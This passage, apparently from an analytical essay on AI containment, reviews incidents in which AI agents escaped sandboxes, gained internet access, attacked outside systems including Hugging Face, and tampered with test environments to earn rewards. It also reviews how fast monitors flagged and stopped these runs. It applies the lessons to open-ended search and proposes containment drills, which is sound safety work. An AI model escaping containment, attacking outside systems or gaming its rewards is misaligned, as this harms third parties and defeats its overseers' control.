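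The new monitoring did better, flagging the access within 15 minutes. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the run did not stop automatically, as it was meant to, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

| Incident | From first unsanctioned act to the alert that led to a stop | From that alert to the stop |
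|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July (counted from 8 July) | 11 days | About 5.5 hours until staff began stopping runs |
| AISI, July | Up to 3 days | Within 1 hour |
| OpenAI, September | Within 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |

Detection has improved a lot, although the table compares very different behaviour. Stopping has not improved as clearly. An agent that can send 18 questions to a chatbot in that time could also send 18 harmful commands to something else.

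OpenAI also said that its reward signal had "already correctly penalised this behaviour", but the agent had contacted the chatbot anyway.

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October in offline environments.

OpenAI has also replayed the recorded July activity with its new monitors switched on. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI knew what had happened in July when it improved the monitors. We also cannot tell from the replay whether anyone would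 have acted on the alert.

Outsiders have also tested the new defences. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses. There is less evidence about AISI's remedies, some of which it was still building when it announced them.

### From a few models to many candidates

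Both incidents involved a few very capable models under reduced safeguards. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, but they were copies of those models. An open-ended search may test thousands of candidates that all differ. Fixing a model fixes a fault in all its copies, but evolved candidates may each fail in a different way, and a monitor trained on earlier generations may miss the failures of later ones.

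The rates of misbehaviour do not apply to other kinds of search either. At three incidents in 141,006 runs, a search of about a million iterations, like FunSearch's, would produce about 21. That estimate is surely too high for short bin-packing programs, which do not plan or try to escape, but it may be too low for a search whose candidates are AI agents with network access.

Selection does carry over, because reinforcement learning is also a search. In a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards by tampering with their test environment, and that they probed beyond the permitted limits more often as training went on. Novelty search could have the same effect without rewarding cheating, because contacting an address that no earlier candidate has reached is new behaviour. Penalising such attempts discourages those the monitor detects,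 but it may also favour candidates whose attempts go unnoticed.

Impossible tasks are another shared danger. A search that invents its own tests, as POET does, can easily invent some that no agent can pass. POET discards obstacle courses that are too hard for its current agents, which saves effort and would also remove this source of danger. A search that tests AI agents should let them report that a task is impossible without losing points.

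OpenAI found that its normal instructions and software for customers could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during these tests. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attacking agents, perhaps too few to cooperate as they did. An evolved program that is not a language model cannot follow such instructions, so it has to be contained entirely from outside.

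The people running the search can test that containment with a drill, in which they add a harmless program to the ordinary candidates and have it try to contact a server they control. The barrier should block the attempt, the monitor should raise an alert, and the run should stop. Each part can fail separately, as in September, so the drill has to check the monitor and the stop even when the barrier holds, for example by deliberately letting one connection through. The drill should be run before the first generation and after every change to the sandbox. A perfect result covers only the kinds of attempt someone thought to include, as with a screen checked against known harmful examples.
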